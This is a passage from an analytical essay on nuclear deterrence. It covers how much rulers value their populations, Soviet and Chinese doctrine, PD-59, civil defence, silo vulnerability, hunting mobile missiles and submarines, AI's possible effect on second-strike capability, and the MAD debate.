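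Even with perfect control, Soviet leaders would have had to understand that the Americans were limiting their attack. General John Meyer, who commanded the American bombers and land-based missiles, doubted in 1973 that the Soviets would see any attack of more than "a few missiles" as limited, especially in a crisis. Kissinger expected them to look for excuses not to escalate. William Colby, the head of the CIA, answered that they might escalate through a misunderstanding.

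In August 1974 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would probably develop ways to fight a limited nuclear war in Europe or against China, but was less likely to adopt the idea of limited nuclear war for intercontinental attacks. The CIA thought China's leaders would probably be interested in restraint because an unlimited war would be catastrophic for them, but it had no evidence that they were planning for limited attacks.

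## When a government places little value on its own people

Sparing a city gives an enemy government a reason to stop fighting only if that government wants to keep the city. Likewise, a peacetime threat to kill 20 million people deters their ruler only if he minds losing them, whether for their sake or his own.

A simple condition, meant only as an illustration, shows how much he has to mind. Let p be the chance of retaliation and H the number of people it would kill. Let v be the weight the ruler gives each of them, from 0 if he is indifferent to 1 if he counts every death in full. Let G be his gain from attacking, measured in fully counted lives. The threat deters him when

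p × v × H > G.

Suppose p is 0.5, H is 20 million and G is 2 million. Then the threat works only if v exceeds 0.2, which means the ruler must count each death as more than a fifth of a life. A bigger threat can make up for some indifference. If retaliation would kill 55 million people, the number in McNamara's 1964 proposal, v only has to exceed about 0.07. But if v is 0, no number of deaths will deter the ruler.

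The condition assumes that the attacker is sure of his gain and that his people are safe if he does not attack. It also gives every death the same weight, which is doubtful. A ruler might accept losing one city but not so many that he had no state left.

### Mao in Moscow

The most famous evidence of a very low v is a speech the Chinese leader Mao Zedong gave on 18 November 1957 at a conference of communist parties in Moscow. In the *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (Mao, 1957), he guessed that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, then said this was probably too low. He said that even if half of humanity died, it "would not be that bad", because the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone, and the population would grow back within fifty or a hundred years. He had already made this argument to the Indian prime minister,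 Jawaharlal Nehru, whom he found more pessimistic.

These remarks are weaker evidence than they sound. Mao was weighing the deaths against a socialist world, so he may have had a very large G rather than a very small v. He was also talking about a war that the West might impose on China. A leader can believe that his country would recover from an attack without wanting one. In the same speech, Mao called the prospect "very scary" and urged his audience to use every means to secure fifteen years of peace.

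Mao also had a good reason to sound fearless. China had no atomic bomb, and he joked that it had only grenades. A country that cannot retaliate is safer if its enemies think threats don't work on it, so a leader who cared a great deal about his people might have said much the same thing.

Mao's treatment of his own country is better evidence. He told the conference that China might overtake Britain in steel in fifteen years. The next year he began the Great Leap Forward, an attempt to industrialise at great speed, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. He was evidently willing to continue a policy he believed in despite a terrible loss of life. But he did not start a nuclear war, even after China had the bomb.

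### Richard Pipes and the Soviet Union

In July 1977 the Harvard historian Richard Pipes published "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" in *Commentary*. According to Friel (2012), Pipes and an earlier writer, Leon Goure, concluded from Soviet military writings that Soviet doctrine aimed to fight a nuclear war, win it and survive as a nation. On this reading, Moscow wanted to be ready to win if war came, but was not necessarily planning an attack. That October, as Gadecki (1977) reported in *U.S. Defense*, Pipes told a dinner audience at Harvard that the Soviet Union would be ahead in almost all aspects of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982.

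Others looked for support in Soviet history. Reason's *Soviet Realism* (1981) argued that the Soviet Union had learned from experience that it could lose huge numbers of people and still win. The men in the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had also served under Stalin, when the state killed millions of its own citizens.

Germany forced the wartime losses on the Soviet Union, so they are weak evidence of what Soviet leaders would have chosen. Stalin chose to kill, but many of his victims were people he regarded as a danger to his rule. Those killings show how little he valued those people, and are a poor guide to how his successors felt about the prospect of losing Leningrad.

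More direct evidence comes from interviews that an American team led by John Hines conducted with 22 senior Soviet military officers and officials between 1989 and 1994. John Battilega summarises them in Sokolski's collection. Nearly all of the interviewees said that the Soviet Union had expected an American first strike. They traced this fear to the German surprise attack of 1941, so the losses that supposedly hardened Soviet leaders had also frightened them.

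By the early 1970s, according to the interviews, informed Soviet officers thought nobody could win a nuclear war in any meaningful sense. The General Staff did not have a working definition of victory, and its planners hoped that some pockets of civilisation would survive. In a 1972 exercise, a simulated American first strike destroyed all the Soviet ground forces, the whole navy and 80 per cent of the long-range aircraft, and covered European Russia with radiation. The results shocked the political leaders, who never took part in another nuclear exercise. General Andrian Danilevich, who directed the writing of the main Soviet planning document, said that they never discussed launching a first strike.

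Retired officials have reasons to present themselves as sensible, and these men contradicted one another on details. The Hines team also repeatedly tried and failed to get into the archives. But the men mostly agreed on the larger points, and not everything they said was reassuring. They said that Soviet plans in the early 1960s centred on striking first if an American attack seemed imminent, and that the Soviet Union sought nuclear superiority until 1985 because its strategists felt safe only when the balance was in their favour.

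Pipes was therefore largely right about what the Soviet Union was preparing for and probably wrong about what its leaders expected to happen. The CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* pointed out that preparing to survive a war and defeat the enemy could itself be a way to prevent one. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Pipes said of Soviet leaders that "they don't want a war", though he added that Hitler had not wanted one either.

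Soviet leaders sounded cautious in public. Khrushchev declared that war with capitalist countries was no longer inevitable, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View*. Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* reports that his successor, Leonid Brezhnev, called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness", and promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. These statements are much weaker evidence than the interviews, because a government planning an attack might have said the same.

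### Why an uncaring ruler might still want his people alive

A dictator who feels nothing for his people still needs farmers, soldiers and engineers. Mao, for example, needed steelworkers to overtake Britain in steel production. In the formula, v covers any reason for wanting people alive, including selfish ones.

Payne describes the general population under authoritarian governments as "instruments of the state". Such governments may see their people that way, but they would still seem to have a reason to avoid losing people they use as instruments. In *Nuclear Strategy and National Style* (Gray, 1981), the strategist Colin Gray drew a more careful distinction, judging that Soviet leaders feared most for the essential assets of their state, not for their citizens. He also considered them cautious and pragmatic. Fear for assets and fear for citizens overlap heavily when the threat is large,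 since a state that had lost its hundred biggest cities would have few essential assets left.

A ruler who values his people only because he needs a country to rule has reason to protect only as many of them as he thinks he needs. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people, and went on developing missiles and nuclear weapons. This suggests that the Kim family, which has ruled since the country's founding, would tolerate losses that would bring down most governments.

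North Korea has not started another full-scale war since the armistice of 1953, though it has attacked South Korea many times on a smaller scale. In 2010 it shelled an island and killed four people. Its restraint is good evidence that something deters it, but not that a threat to its people does, because the Kims would also lose their army, their power and probably their lives in such a war.

### Threatening the rulers themselves

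A threat against things the ruler does value can make up for a low v. Let K be the value he puts on his own life, his party's power and his armed forces, measured in the same units as G. If retaliation would destroy these as well, it deters him when

p(vH + K) > G.

If p, H and G are as before but v is only 0.05, his expected loss from the threat to his people is 0.5 million, far below the gain of 2 million. He will hold back only if K is greater than 3 million.

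American officials reasoned in much the same way in the late 1970s. Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, said the United States should threaten what Soviet leaders appeared to prize. Payne quotes him as listing their nuclear and conventional forces, the hardened shelters that protected their control centres, and "their own lives".

In *Presidential Directive/NSC-59* (Carter, 1980), known as PD-59 and signed on 25 July 1980, Carter called the new approach a "countervailing strategy" and asked for flexible plans, and for forces and communications that would keep working during a long war. White House officials expected to find targets by satellite, attack them and look again, according to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012).

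The people behind PD-59 wanted different things from it. William Odom, the army officer who wrote the first draft, gives his account in Sokolski's collection. When he reviewed the existing war plan, he found that it covered only the first six to ten hours. He mainly wanted to locate Soviet armies by satellite as they advanced into western Europe and hit them, which he thought made more sense than attacking cities, empty silos or the leaders' headquarters. His draft would have abolished the big preplanned attack, but he gave this up to get the Pentagon's agreement.

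A member of a secret panel on Soviet strategy, apparently Pipes, told the broadcaster WGBH that Carter issued PD-59 after his own officials concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war. Odom confirms that Soviet preparations changed minds in the Pentagon, but says that nobody working on the directive imagined winning such a war. Civilian populations were still targets, as papers from late in Carter's presidency confirm (Amadae 2015, *Deterrence*).

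Somebody leaked PD-59 within weeks, and front-page stories claimed that the directive made nuclear war more likely by lowering the threshold for using nuclear weapons, according to History News Network's *Jimmy Carter's nuclear war plans*. The reaction in Moscow was probably more important. Soviet officials told the Hines team that they had seen PD-59 as a plan to kill their leaders in a surprise attack. The fear was reasonable, since missiles that could destroy a command bunker in retaliation could also destroy one in a first strike. Targeting leaders also gives them a reason to launch early, or to arrange for retaliation after their deaths, as the Soviet Union tried to do with Perimeter.

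Schelling had warned that killing leaders also makes a war harder to end, because surviving commanders might go on firing with nobody left to stop them. The limited options of 1974 therefore let the president spare Soviet leadership centres at first. But if Soviet leaders knew that the Americans would want them alive to negotiate, the threat to kill them would frighten them less.

The United States makes this kind of threat to North Korea openly. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy said that a North Korean nuclear attack on America or its allies "will result in the end of that regime". The threat gives Kim Jong Un a strong reason not to attack in peacetime, but it could fail if he were losing a conventional war. If he expected the Americans to overthrow him whatever he did, he would have little to lose by using his nuclear weapons.

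### Hostages of unequal value

Suppose two countries can each kill 20 million of the other's people, and each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of retaliation if it attacks. The first government counts every death among its people in full, while the second counts each as a tenth of a death. The expected loss from attacking is therefore 10 million lives to the first government and the equivalent of 1 million to the second. Although the threats are equal, a gain worth 5 million lives would tempt only the second government to attack. To restore the balance, the first country would have to threaten 200 million people, which is more than seven times the population of North Korea.

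The difference also matters in a crisis that might get out of control. Suppose a government would gain 1 if its opponent gave way and lose 99 if war broke out. It should give way once the risk of war passes 1 per cent, but a ruler who counts only a tenth of the same losses can hold out until the risk is about 9 per cent. Because the more humane government will usually give way first, a ruler can gain by appearing not to care about the population, so boasts of indifference are weak evidence that the ruler is indifferent.

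A government can also hold the people of its adversary's ally hostage. Seoul, South Korea's capital, is about 50 kilometres from the border with North Korea, and roughly half of the country's 52 million people live in and around it. North Korean artillery could therefore kill large numbers of them without nuclear weapons or long-range missiles. In 1994, when North Korea could not strike any American city, the United States considered bombing the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon but held back, partly because it feared what a war would do to the South.

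Threatening an ally's people deters the protector only as far as the protector values their lives. If the United States valued South Korean lives as much as American ones, a threat to Seoul would deter it from attacking North Korea as well as a threat to Los Angeles would. If it valued them much less, it might attack anyway, and South Koreans would suffer for a decision they had not made. South Koreans therefore have a reason to restrain the United States as well as North Korea.

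The Soviet Union did something similar in Europe with its SS-20 missiles, which could reach western European cities but not the American mainland. According to the officials interviewed for the Hines study, Soviet planners hoped that the threat of firing them would stop NATO from using nuclear weapons if NATO was losing a conventional war.

### Evacuation and shelters

A government that shelters its people or evacuates its cities takes some of the hostages away from its enemy. In the first example, retaliation would kill 20 million people, and v had to be above 0.2 for the threat to deter. If evacuation cut the deaths to 5 million, v would have to be above 0.8. If it cut them to below 4 million, the threat would not deter even a ruler who counted every life in full.

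Pipes treated Soviet civil defence as a sign that Moscow had rejected mutual vulnerability. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview, he said that leaders and the masses had different kinds of protection, and mentioned leadership shelters and evacuation programmes. The shelters are not evidence that leaders cared about anyone else. But leaders who placed no value on ordinary people would be unlikely to evacuate them, so the evacuation programmes count against the idea that Soviet leaders did not mind losing their population.

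American civil defence was tiny by comparison. Odom found that it cost about $120 million a year in the late 1970s, while polls showed that most Americans thought the government was spending as much as $6 billion. He considered it highly immoral to plan for nuclear war without trying to save more people. Studies at the time suggested that a dollar spent on civil defence would prevent much more damage than a dollar spent on weapons to destroy Soviet missiles. In August 1978 Carter issued a directive that recognised civil defence as part of the strategic balance, but it set no budget and did not choose between shelters and evacuation.

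Evacuation is also dangerous in a crisis. Emptying a large city would probably take days, and an enemy would see the traffic by satellite. It could not easily tell whether the government was moving people because it feared an attack or because it planned one. Either explanation would make war seem closer. Shelters built over many years are less alarming, because their construction doesn't coincide with any particular crisis.

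Neither measure removes everyone from danger. Evacuees are still exposed to fallout, and they need food, water and somewhere to sleep. They also have to go home eventually, because a country cannot run its factories for long without their workers.

An enemy can respond by aiming at things that cannot be moved. David Yost, also writing in Sokolski's collection, says that around 1980 French officials began to talk less about killing the Soviet population and more about destroying the country's economy and administration. They expected new submarine missiles with several warheads each, but they also wanted an answer to Soviet civil defence. They argued that Moscow would find the damage hard to accept even if many people escaped immediate death, because the survivors would have lost their homes and workplaces.

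## Precise weapons, better sensors and the survival of retaliatory forces

A government could protect its population from an enemy's weapons by evacuating its cities or by destroying the weapons before the enemy fires them. During most of the Cold War, neither superpower could expect to destroy them all, because too many of its warheads would have missed the enemy's silos and it could not find every weapon the enemy had hidden. Accuracy and sensors have both improved greatly since then.

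### How accuracy threatens silos

A warhead destroys a silo only if it explodes close enough. Let LR, the lethal radius, be the greatest distance at which the blast would still destroy the silo. Let CEP, short for circular error probable, be the median miss distance, so that half of all warheads land closer to the target than this and half land farther away. The chance that one warhead destroys the silo is then

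1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²).

If misses follow the same bell curve in every direction, the chance of missing by more than a distance r is one half raised to the power (r/CEP)². This chance is one half when r equals the CEP and falls very quickly beyond that. In the table, the lethal radius is 200 metres and the attacker fires one warhead at each of 400 silos.

| Median miss distance | Chance of destroying a silo | Silos left |
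|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 16% | about 336 |
| 200 m | 50% | about 200 |
| 100 m | 94% | about 25 |
| 50 m | over 99.99% | probably none |

Accuracy matters much more than explosive power, as Snyder (2024) explains in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*. A warhead's lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, so halving the miss distance helps as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. In Schelling's missile duel, where every shot had an even chance of destroying its target, an attacker needed 800 missiles to reduce a force of 400 to 100. With a 94 per cent chance, 320 warheads would be enough.

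An accurate attacker can also use smaller warheads, which would kill fewer people near the silos. The Pentagon's 1975 estimates of up to 18 million American deaths assumed large warheads and heavy fallout. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that very small warheads landing within metres of their targets could reduce the death toll of a disarming attack to tens of thousands. If so, an attacker could remove the threat to its own people and still be able to threaten nearly all of the enemy's population.

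Some non-nuclear missiles may also be accurate enough to destroy silos. A conventional blast is too brief to destroy a silo the way a nuclear blast does, so Snyder calculated the effect of an underground explosion that shakes the missile inside. He found that American Tomahawk and JASSM cruise missiles, whose median miss distance is under three metres, would usually have well over a 90 per cent chance of success. But they fly much more slowly than ballistic missiles, so a country that saw them coming would have more time to launch its own missiles. Since 2011 Russia has insisted that any new arms treaty cover such weapons.

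### Why an attacker could not rely on the formula

A Soviet warhead of the early 1980s had a median miss distance of about 250 metres and could destroy an American Minuteman silo if it exploded within about 300 metres of it. On these figures, one warhead had a 63 per cent chance of destroying the silo, and two had an 86 per cent chance. Calculations like this led to warnings of a "window of vulnerability", during which the Soviet Union could destroy most of America's land-based missiles.

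Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, showed how much the calculation left out. They estimated that about a quarter of the Soviet missiles would fail, which alone reduced the 86 per cent to 72. Some errors would also affect many warheads at once. If Soviet maps put a whole missile field slightly too far south, or an unexpected wind blew over it, every warhead aimed there would miss in the same direction. Independent errors tend to average out over many warheads, but shared errors do not, so they make the result of an attack harder to predict.

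Attacking warheads could also destroy one another. The first explosion would produce radiation, violent winds and a cloud of debris, any of which could wreck a warhead arriving soon afterwards. Nobody could rehearse such an attack. The United States typically test-fired a new missile over the Pacific 25 to 30 times early in its deployment and five to ten times a year after that. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half of the American silo missiles.

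Better guidance has removed some of these doubts, but missiles can still fail to launch. If one in ten fails, about 40 of the 400 silos would survive one shot at each, even with perfect aim. As Snyder notes, the United States mostly settled its long argument about vulnerable silos by doing nothing. If it had lost the silos, it would still have had its submarines.

### The claims of Lieber and Press

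Lieber and Press (2006) argued in *The End of MAD?* (mutual assured destruction) that by 2006 the United States was close to being able to destroy the whole long-range nuclear arsenal of Russia or China in a first strike. They modelled a surprise attack on Russia in peacetime. Mother Jones (2006) reported that they deliberately assumed American weapons would be much less accurate and reliable than expected, and that the modelled attack still destroyed Russia's whole long-range arsenal.

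Their argument depended partly on the decline of Russia's forces. Russia had 55 per cent fewer intercontinental missiles, 39 per cent fewer strategic bombers and 80 per cent fewer missile submarines than in 1990, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Study offers sobering analysis of U.S. nuclear dominance*. An attacker therefore had fewer targets, but *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) pointed out that it had to destroy "literally every single one" of the launchers to make retaliation impossible.

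Podvig (2006), in *Open to question*, objected that Lieber and Press relied on questionable assumptions about the state of Russian forces. *Beyond MAD* (Safranchuk, 2006) describes how other Russian commentators called the thesis illogical and irresponsible, and speculated about why it had appeared. The assumption of surprise is probably the weakest part of the model. An American president would be most tempted to strike first during a serious crisis, when Russia would probably have sent more submarines to sea and moved its mobile missiles out of their garrisons. Lieber and Press thought an attack unlikely, but expected the American advantage to influence international politics anyway.

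Eleven years later, in *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued more broadly that technology was making nuclear weapons harder to protect and to hide. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary of the article, says that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and would now have about a 90 per cent chance. By the formula, the median miss has shrunk to about a fifth of its 1985 size relative to the lethal radius.

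Lieber and Press write in their summary that a plausible strike could now eliminate even 200 hardened silos. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, firing one at each silo would leave about 20 silos intact on average, and firing two would leave about two. But with two warheads per silo, the chance that no silo survives is only about 13 per cent. Using three per silo, or 600 in total, raises that chance to about 82 per cent, as long as no error affects several silos at once and the owner doesn't launch its missiles before the warheads arrive. Lieber and Press are right that silos have become much more vulnerable, but an attacker that must destroy every silo still takes a considerable risk.

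Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged the article in an exchange with Lieber and Press, *New Era or New Error?* (2019). Snyder's later work on cruise missiles partly supports Lieber and Press on the vulnerability of silos. The vulnerability of mobile weapons is harder to judge.

### Searching for bombers, mobile missiles and submarines

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and about 10 of those destroyed. Many of the aircraft were bombers that could carry nuclear weapons.

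The attack showed that an enemy with no nuclear weapons could damage part of a nuclear force cheaply and from close by. Russia remained far from losing its ability to retaliate, because it still had its silos, mobile missiles and submarines.

Mobile missiles used to be very hard to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's. Since then, according to Lieber and Press's summary, the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and equipment for intercepting signals. Radar works at night and through cloud, while drones can watch one area for hours. Software can compare the images they collect with known images of launchers much faster than human analysts can.

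Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the search for mobile missile launchers in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A sensor can be useful without giving a launcher's exact position, because an attacker can bombard the whole area where the launcher must be. A smaller area takes fewer warheads. The area grows with the square of the launcher's speed and the square of the time since the last sighting, so doubling either one makes it four times as large.

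The owner of mobile launchers has other cheap ways to make them harder to find. It can hide them under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and move them when fewer sensors cover the area. It can also jam signals or, in a war, attack satellites to create gaps in coverage. A country with 100 launchers and 300 convincing decoys makes its enemy track 400 vehicles. Even without decoys, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of locating each of 100 launchers would have only about a 37 per cent chance of locating them all, if each search succeeded or failed independently. With a 95 per cent chance of locating each launcher, the chance of locating them all would be below 1 per cent.

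Finding the launchers is only the first step. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that an attacker would have to track launchers across a large country, send their positions to its forces and hit them before they moved again. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together, so the effect of a better sensor is hard to judge until the other side has had time to respond.

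The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 suggests that militaries have become better at finding mobile missile launchers. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) lists the vulnerability of road-mobile missiles among the problems North Korea should address. But hunting launchers with aircraft day after day is easier than destroying all of them before any can fire a nuclear weapon.

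Submarines are even harder to find because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies mainly listen for them. Low-frequency sound travels a long way underwater, but currents and temperature distort it, ships add noise, and modern submarines are extremely quiet. Winter-Levy mentions that submarines sometimes collide because neither detects the other. Navies can also look for the small magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, or use satellite radar to look for a faint wake on the surface. Combining many weak signals might reveal a submarine that no single sensor could detect.

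The United States had some success tracking Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. They were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. Lieber and Press say that at times the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was very good at tracking them from the 1960s to the 1980s, but says it was never good enough for a completely disarming strike.

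A navy can also protect its missile submarines by making them quieter, playing recordings of submarine noise to mislead listeners, and keeping them near home, where its own sensors can detect intruders. Russia and China already tend to operate theirs near home. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for at least another 20 years.

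### The dispute over counterforce

The United States could save lives by destroying only some of an enemy's weapons, so planners have to decide whether it is worth trying to destroy most of them. Supporters of damage limitation think losing two cities would be very different from losing twenty. Their opponents think any nuclear retaliation would be so terrible that the difference would hardly affect a president's decision.

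Damage limitation prevents a smaller share of deaths than the share of weapons it destroys, because the surviving weapons can hit the largest cities. McNamara's 1964 figures for Soviet cities illustrate this, though they depend on the size and spread of the population. By those figures, destroying three-quarters of a force of 400 warheads would prevent 43 million of 68 million deaths, or about 63 per cent, and destroying half would prevent only about a third.

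Colin Gray and Keith Payne argued for damage limitation in their 1980 article "Victory Is Possible". They thought that attacks on Soviet forces, combined with missile defences and civil defence, could limit American deaths to about 20 million, and that this would make American threats more believable. A government that expects to survive a war can threaten one more convincingly. But their estimate assumed that the attacks and defences would work, and a president would have had to decide without knowing whether they would.

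Matthew Kroenig's *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) argues that nuclear superiority helps even when the enemy can retaliate, because a country that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run more risk of one. If a government could gain 1 unit in a crisis or lose 99 in a war, halving the loss raises the risk of war it can accept from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. The government benefits if its opponent recognises this advantage and backs down, but if the opponent is as stubborn as before, the crisis becomes more dangerous for both.

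In "Should the United States Reject MAD?" (2016), Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued against American efforts to limit the damage China could do in a nuclear war. In their view, China could largely offset these efforts, which would add little to deterrence while straining relations and increasing the pressure to escalate in a crisis.

The two sides also disagree about arms races. NIPP's *Proceedings November 2023* (2024), from an American institute that favours counterforce, argues that Russia and China began expanding their arsenals well before the current American modernisation. This rebuts the claim that the newest American weapons started the expansion, but it is a weaker response to the possibility that China was reacting to older American improvements, including those Lieber and Press described in 2006.

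Lieber and Press had earlier written that China was modernising its nuclear forces at a "glacial pace". In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), they expected China's deployed arsenal of about 350 warheads to double within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. This growth makes a disarming American strike much harder, though fear of such a strike may not be the main reason for it.

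Lieber and Press recommend that the United States improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid further cuts to its arsenal. They acknowledge that this may provoke arms races but expect them anyway, because the satellites and precise weapons that threaten nuclear forces are also essential in conventional war. They are right that restraint in nuclear weapons alone would not reassure an enemy who feared conventional missiles. A smaller arsenal also gives those missiles fewer targets to hit.

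### Whether AI could end second-strike capability

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has predicted that AI systems far more intelligent than humans could find an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are not sure he is wrong. They warn against both underrating AGI and assuming it could do anything. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

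Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI will probably not end second-strike capability. They assume that the ocean will stay noisy and opaque even if software gets much better at interpreting faint signals. Covering the ocean would take an enormous number of sensors, some of them in waters where the enemy could sabotage them. An attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same moment, and a single missed one might carry as many as 200 warheads.

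Pimpale expects a country with a large lead in AI to overcome these obstacles by building on a scale that nobody can afford today. Large networks of satellites would use radar to look for wakes and lasers to look below the surface. He accepts that the satellites would keep losing track of submarines, so underwater drones would have to follow them. Horowitz doubts that drones could do this, because they are small, run short of power and have trouble communicating underwater. They would need better batteries and electronics as well as better AI. So far Pimpale's case rests on research showing that radar can detect a wake in certain conditions, which does not establish that every submarine could be followed at once.

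The disagreement about countermeasures is mostly about cost. Winter-Levy and Lalwani assume that a threatened country will respond and can do so without equally advanced AI, since decoys, netting and faster trucks are not sophisticated. Pimpale replies that the leader may be able to build sensors and weapons more cheaply than its rival can build countermeasures. He expects AI to cut the leader's military hardware costs by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, because much of the cost comes from engineering, testing and paperwork.

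Pimpale's evidence supports less than a tenfold reduction in cost. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and administration make up 50 to 70 per cent of spending. Eliminating all of that would cut costs by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of manufacturing and launching. Pimpale gives the example of an interceptor whose price falls from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. After a tenfold reduction, the interceptor would cost $1 million, as much as the missile it was meant to stop.

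Speed could matter more than cost. Winter-Levy says the main question is whether a country gains an advantage from AI faster than its rivals can adapt. If progress took decades, rivals could respond at each step. If AI went from below human ability to far above it within months, a rival might be vulnerable for a while. It might not know this, because it could detect thousands of new satellites but not better software for analysing existing satellite images. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that progress this fast could change their conclusion.

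Even then, they think a president would hesitate to launch hundreds of weapons based on an AI system's assessment that every target had been found. Nobody could test that assessment without starting the war. The United States was also the only nuclear power for several years after 1945 and did not use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because no rival was then about to acquire an overwhelming advantage of its own.

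AI might also prevent retaliation by attacking the networks that carry warnings and launch orders. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which has shown that AI can discover software vulnerabilities, as a reason to expect attacks that delay or confuse a warning system. Goldstein and Salib note that nobody can hack the weapons directly because they are not on any network, though the systems that transmit orders may be more vulnerable. An attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery. Even cutting off a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order it if Britain has been destroyed.

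Horowitz is more interested in how governments will behave than in whether a disarming strike is possible. He argues that the more confident a country is that its weapons would survive an attack, the less willing it will be to risk automating its nuclear forces. Such confidence may be one reason American officials have been unenthusiastic about automation. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may find automation more tempting because their forces are more vulnerable.

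Horowitz limits his argument to AI built for particular tasks, so it doesn't cover the sudden lead in general AI that worries Pimpale. Together, though, the two arguments suggest that if one country's sensors make its rivals less sure their weapons would survive, the rivals have more reason to automate, even if the sensors are never good enough for a first strike. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise warn that unfounded fears of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

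Goldstein and Salib write that a frightened government could give more people launch authority, or build a system like Perimeter that fires automatically unless somebody keeps stopping it. A weaker country could hide a large stockpile on its own territory and threaten to explode it there, hoping that the damage to the climate would deter everyone. No missile defence could stop such an explosion, and the hostages would include the country's own people.

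## Missile defence and the attempt to end mutual vulnerability

A country that cannot destroy all its enemy's missiles on the ground might still shoot them down in flight. If it could do that reliably, its people would no longer be hostages. Strategists have argued since the 1960s about whether to try, partly because they disagree about whether mutual vulnerability is a policy that governments can drop or a fact they cannot change. If it is a fact, because any country with enough nuclear weapons can destroy any other, then trying to escape it would be expensive and would fail, and might make war more likely.

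### The argument over MAD

Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute in New York, considered mutual vulnerability a bad policy. He added "mutual" to McNamara's phrase "assured destruction" and drew attention to the resulting initials, MAD. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001) dates this to a 1969 New York Times article, though other accounts give 1962 or 1971. Brennan accepted that technology and politics might leave both populations exposed for a while, but he objected to making that a goal. He argued that nobody should deliberately build a system that would exterminate millions of innocent people if it failed.

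Brennan was partly attacking a budgeting device as if it were a philosophy. McNamara's adviser William Kaufmann later called assured destruction "a white lie".

Fred Iklé, another American strategist, criticised mutual vulnerability on different grounds in "Can Nuclear Deterrence Last Out the Century?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1973. He wrote that the American method of preventing nuclear war rested on the mass killing of hostages, which people had condemned since the Dark Ages. He also thought the method would eventually fail, because a threat cannot deter an accident or a leader who no longer weighs the consequences. Forces that could kill millions within minutes made both dangers worse. Brennan wanted missile defences, but Iklé mainly wanted weapons that could survive an attack without having to be fired quickly, and that were aimed at military and industrial targets.

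Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who advised the government on missile defence, replied that October that the hostage relationship was a fact. Each country had thousands of warheads, a few hundred could destroy the other, and no foreseeable defence could stop enough of them. Even if a president renounced the threat to Soviet cities in all speeches and war plans, the people living in those cities would be just as exposed.

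Spurgeon Keeny and Panofsky extended the argument in *Nuclear weapons in the 1980s*, a 1981 *Foreign Affairs* article better known by its subtitle, "MAD versus NUTS". NUTS, or Nuclear Utilization Target Selection, was their name for plans to fight a nuclear war by choosing targets carefully. They argued that both populations remained hostages regardless of such plans, and that the plans might increase the danger by making nuclear war seem acceptable.

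Panofsky was right about the superpowers. A defence that stopped 90 per cent of 2,000 one-megaton warheads would still let 200 through, enough by McNamara's estimates to kill tens of millions of Soviet citizens. But governments had chosen to build those warheads and could reduce their number. His argument is also much weaker when the attacker has only a few missiles.

### How a shield helps the side that strikes first

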